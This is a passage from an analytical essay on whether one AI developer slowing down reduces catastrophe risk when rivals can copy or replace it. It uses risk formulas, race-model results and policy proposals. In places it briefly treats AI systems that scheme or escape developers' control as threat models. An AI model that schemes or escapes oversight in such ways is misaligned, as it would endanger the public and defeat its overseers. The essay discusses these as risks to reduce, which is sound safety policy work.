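When the leader is seven months ahead, the follower advances at the normal pace of 1. The follower slows only slightly during the leader's pause and advances 2.7 months. The leader pulls away after it resumes because the follower has less to copy.

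| Follower | Lead before | Lead after the pause | Lead a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nothing | 7 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Copies half, and copying stops with the leader | 7 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Copies half, and can still copy existing work | 7 months | 4.3 months | 5.9 months |

The AI Futures Project's estimates imply a similar share of copying. If China needed a year to close a lead of four to eight months while American companies stood still, it would be progressing at a third to two thirds of its normal speed. The rest of its normal progress, about half at the middle of that range, must therefore come from American companies.

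But if followers could still copy existing work, a follower that got half its progress from copying would close a six-month lead in about eight months. Closing it would take a full year only if about 80 percent of the follower's progress came from copying. The project is therefore probably right that slowing American companies would slow China, but China may catch up in less than the year the project expects.

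The two rows with copying also assume that every company worth copying slows down. If only one does, followers can copy its rivals instead, as Moonshot reportedly did with Google and Meta. A company that slows down alone would probably lose nearly the full three months, no matter how much the followers copy.

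## Does one leader's restraint reduce risk if its rivals train without it?

A company that slows down alone loses its lead, and the loss is worth accepting only if slowing down makes a disaster less likely. People who make the replacement argument think it doesn't, because a less careful rival would reach the same capability a few months later and create the same danger. The careful company would meanwhile have fallen behind and have less influence over how everyone else builds AI.

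Anthropic was founded partly on this reasoning. In a statement quoted by the legal website Lawfare, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic delayed its first Claude, but ChatGPT sped up the race anyway, which gives the argument some support.

### Who accepts the argument and who rejects it

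Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In his November essay, he argued against a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In June, he had compared a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. An Anthropic paper about the United States and China in 2028 describes democracies' main task as not squandering the advantage they already have.

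Others state the argument more bluntly. In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical article, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. It also describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI War".

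Andreessen and Trump fear that the wrong country will control powerful AI, while Amodei also fears that nobody will control it. A system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous whichever country built it, so a safer training method reduces that danger. But the method doesn't stop a rival government from getting ahead, and it may help that government if it delays the leader for long.

In the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that democracies have to be first, but also that every month of lead matters for safety, because a neck-and-neck race would force both sides to abandon caution. On that view, a lead is valuable partly because it lets the leader be careful.

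Critics mostly doubt that a short delay would have such grave results. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with swordsmen, which assumes a three-year gap, whereas the penalties developers are weighing are mostly measured in months.

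Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself after catching up. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. Amodei also argues against a pause because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. If those reasons alone are enough, an agreement with China would not change his mind, and the replacement argument matters less to his case than it appears to.

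### How the risks add up

Suppose three developers each have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

or 1 − 0.8³, which is 48.8 percent. If one developer adopts a safer method that lowers its own risk to 5 percent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8², or 39.2 percent.

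The developer has cut its own risk by 15 points, but the total falls by only 9.6. Its caution makes a difference only if neither of the others causes a disaster, and the chance of that is 64 percent. With N developers, the reduction is

reduction = 15 points × 0.8^(N − 1)

With six developers, one careful developer lowers the total risk only from 73.8 to 68.9 percent. That is 10 percent of the reduction all six could achieve together, compared with 28 percent when there are three developers.

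The developers' risks probably aren't independent. Leading developers use similar methods and hire one another's researchers, so a flaw in standard training could produce a scheming model at all of them. In the extreme case, where they all fail together or not at all, the total risk is 20 percent however many developers there are. One careful developer doesn't change that, because the others still fail whenever the standard method fails. But if they all copy the careful developer's method, the total risk falls to 5 percent.

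The opposite assumption is that only the first very capable system matters. If it escaped control, it might prevent anyone from building a second, and if it didn't, its owner might use it to defend against later ones. Gan's race model similarly stops counting danger once AI surpasses top human experts, on the grounds, for example, that a system still under control could help align its successors. If only the first system matters, the leader's restraint lowers the risk from 20 to 5 percent, as long as the leader is still first.

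| Assumption | Nobody careful | One developer careful | All careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, independent risks | 48.8% | 39.2% | 14.3% |
| Six developers, independent risks | 73.8% | 68.9% | 26.5% |
| Any number of developers, all fail together | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Only the first system matters, and the careful developer builds it | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Only the row where all developers fail together supports the claim that restraint merely postpones the whole danger. When the risks are independent, the careful developer permanently removes its own share. The table doesn't account for the fact that restraint can make the leader lose first place and can change what its rivals do.

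### What the leader can do with its months

A careful developer stays ahead if its capability penalty is smaller than its lead. Scott Alexander makes this case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that is a loss of effective compute, it equals one to three days of progress.

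Alexander's estimate is reasonable for tests, reports and similar duties, but it does not settle the question for restrictions on training, which could carry far larger capability penalties. According to Kumari, Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

The leader can also use its months of lead to protect everyone from the systems that rivals will build later. Amodei argues in the November essay that the same kind of AI, used well, is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A company that withholds a model with strong hacking skills could use it to find weaknesses in important software, so the owners can fix them before a rival's model finds them.

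Extra time to prepare helps more with some dangers than others. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A few months are enough to fix a lot of software but probably not to prepare a country for a new disease.

The leader can also use the time for safety research, whose value depends on whether rivals adopt the results. In Gan's calibration, each month of safety research lowers all later danger by about 8 percent. If four months of the leader's research protected its rivals as much as the leader, a rival's 20 percent risk would fall to about 15 percent. The total risk would then fall from 39.2 percent to 31.4 percent with three developers, and from 68.9 percent to 57.8 percent with six. With six developers, that reduction is more than twice the one from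 the leader's own caution.

I would not rely on these exact figures. Gan fitted the 8 percent to a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and in his model one developer's research does not protect another. A method that works on the leader's system may fail on a rival's different design, and a rival in a hurry may not use it if the capability penalty is large. But the comparison suggests that when many developers are careless, a careful one should care at least as much about publishing its methods and keeping their capability penalty small as about its own restraint.

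One leader's restraint is close to the "race to the top," which Amodei says means leading by example, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the main difficulty is that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that it works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the claim that a careful developer loses its influence if it loses first place.

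Some evidence suggests that rivals follow an example if doing so requires little sacrifice. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also let in independent evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. No rival has publicly matched Anthropic's delay to pretraining. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* thought Musk might cooperate if someone got really serious about pausing, since he has often called superintelligence very dangerous. That is a guess, and xAI has released new models while warning about them.

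Misuse classifiers are a better example of how restraint spreads. Copying Anthropic's first generation would have been a real sacrifice for a rival, but the second takes so little compute to run that rivals have little reason not to adopt it. The developer that accepts the early penalty and then reduces it makes the method practical for everyone.

### One restrained developer against a common rule

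Gan calculates how much one developer's restraint reduces risk when its rivals can respond. His baseline has three evenly matched developers and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He holds one developer at a lower research share, finds the shares the other two would choose, and compares the result with a rule that holds all three at the lower share.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share in response | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
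|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If only one developer nearly stops its research, the chance of catastrophe falls about a quarter as much as it would under the common rule. Most of that reduction comes from removing the developer's own danger. If its rivals had kept going at 50 percent, the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent. Their partial slowdown lowers it by another four points.

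The two rivals slow down because, with one developer out of the running, each wins the prize half the time instead of a third. A company with better odds has more to lose in a catastrophe and less of the prize left to win. By Gan's formulas, it would accept another month of delay in return for a reduction in danger of about 7.5 percent, down from 8.3 percent.

A milder act of restraint could have the opposite effect. Let Π be the value of the prize, B the value of each company's other business and N the number of developers. When all the developers are level and one slows slightly, its rivals slow too if

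Π / B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. Gan's baseline sits exactly on the boundary, with a ratio of 3 and three developers, so a small step changes nothing. With four developers, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times each company's other business. In a crowded field, then, rivals are more likely to answer a small sacrifice by going slightly faster.

Gan also finds that a voluntary promise by all three developers would fail without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again from the common rule's pace.

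A binding rule about safety effort alone is not enough either. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research but could choose its speed, all three would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. The developers in this example serve no customers because the model leaves out income during the race, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

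Gan's comparison probably understates what a real leader could achieve, because his restrained developer has no lead and shares nothing it learns. But his model also leaves out foreign companies that would continue regardless, which could make it overstate the effect. In his model, one of three equal developers can remove at most about a third of the danger unless it changes what the others do. That result follows from the setup and doesn't depend on his more doubtful inputs.

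### If every developer published at once

If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier. Gan finds that this would slow them to the pace of a common rule without limiting their research directly.

Nobody could then get ahead, so no developer would gain at its rivals' expense by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance every other developer's system, spreading the danger and the benefit of earlier arrival across the industry in the same proportion. A developer deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh the danger against the earlier arrival just as the industry as a whole would. In the calibrated example, average research effort falls as much as it does under the common rule.

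Real releases fall short of this in three ways. Developers usually publish after a delay and keep their head start until then. With Gan's numbers, four months of secrecy would raise a developer's odds against a rival by about 35 percent. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

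Open-weight models have all three problems. A company that publishes a model's parameters can keep its training data and methods to itself, and can finish its next model before publishing the previous one. Most of the companies that publish weights are also followers. American leaders can study Chinese open-weight models while keeping their own best systems closed, so the leaders still gain from speed. Gan's result therefore doesn't imply that today's open-weight releases make the race safer.

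The AI Futures Project's proposal for published safety research uses the same incentive on a smaller scale. Companies would have to publish what they did with a set share of their compute, so a company that used it for capability research would pay for work that benefited all its competitors too. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the share once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research. The race would continue, because most compute would remain outside the scheme.

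### Published models can't be withdrawn

The replacement argument is hardest to answer for open-weight models, because no agreement can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A deal with Z.ai, for example, could affect its next model but not those copies. In the risk formula, each user who removes a model's safeguards adds another factor to the product.

The leader's restraint can still affect when these models reach a dangerous level and how well prepared everyone is when they do. If a leader discovers that its new model can break into well-defended networks, defenders have perhaps four to seven months, going by the lag in July, before someone publishes a model with the same skill. Withholding the leader's model protects them only during those months.

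A slower leader may also give open-weight developers less to copy. *America First*, by mtslive, suggests that if American companies coordinated their pace, open models elsewhere would probably slow too. It adds that companies could slow the publication of new capabilities more than their internal progress, which might preserve the American lead. mtslive calls all of this speculation.

The second suggestion would help against misuse by the public but not much against scheming, because a scheming model can do harm without being sold. If the company kept improving its internal models at full speed, the public would see a slowdown while the most dangerous systems continued to advance.

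### Foreign developers may still agree

A foreign company that hasn't yet trained a dangerous model can still decide not to, and its government can make it wait. The first reactions to Amodei's September proposal were discouraging. Besides Trump's refusal, Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook" and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Soon afterwards, though, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline wouldn't limit training, but governments that can't exchange reports of accidents are unlikely to agree on anything harder.

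Most people who want AI development to stop completely have a mutual pause in mind, according to Astral Codex Ten. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks primarily for an international treaty that China would also sign. The argument that rivals would take the place of a developer that holds back doesn't apply to such a treaty, as long as the treaty works.

The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years and potentially decades of extra time, compared with about a year from American rules alone. Such agreements would be difficult to carry out because governments would have to agree on inspectors and find computing power that either side had hidden. Auditors inside companies may be enough for domestic rules, but an agreement between rival states would probably need checks in the hardware itself, such as monitors on data center networks.

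The project still recommends that the United States start alone. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI development to be safe, and if it doesn't, the American experience would help set up an agreement later. American companies could also accept a stricter limit on risk if China regulated too, and the United States could loosen the limit and speed up again if China accelerated.

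A government that can reverse a slowdown need not lose the whole lead, which partly answers the replacement argument. But it has to notice in time that a rival is catching up, which is hard when estimates of a rival's lag vary so much.

### When restraint could make things worse

The replacement argument is at its most serious when restraint costs the leader first place and the rival that takes over is more dangerous than the leader would have been. Suppose only the first system matters. If the leader doesn't hold back, it is certain to be first and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it does hold back, its own risk is 5 percent, but it finishes first only with probability q. Otherwise a rival with risk R finishes first, and the overall risk is

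risk = 5% × q + R × (1 − q)

If the rival is as dangerous as the unrestrained leader, so that R is 20 percent, restraint lowers the risk as long as the leader has any chance of staying first. To break even, the leader needs a 40 percent chance of staying first if R is 30 percent, and a 67 percent chance if R is 50 percent.

People who fear authoritarian control will also count a rival's safe victory as a loss. If they consider it half as bad as a disaster, a hostility of 0.5 in the two-team race game, then victory by a rival with a 20 percent risk of disaster is 60 percent as bad as a certain disaster. The leader then needs a 73 percent chance of staying first for restraint to reduce the expected loss. Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about restraint because one of them cares more about who wins.

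The most important assumptions are therefore how much of its lead the leader gives up, how much worse a rival's victory would be, and whether the first system decides the outcome. If every system adds to the risk, the number of careless developers and the sharing of safety methods matter most, and restraint lowers the total risk at least a little unless rivals speed up in response.

These conditions favor modest restraint in the present race. A delay of two or three months could easily change whether OpenAI or Anthropic is first, but there is little evidence that either is much more dangerous than the other. Americans may consider a Chinese leader worse, but a delay that short would not put a Chinese developer in front. A delay of six months or more by one American company alone is much harder to defend, unless it also slows the companies behind it.
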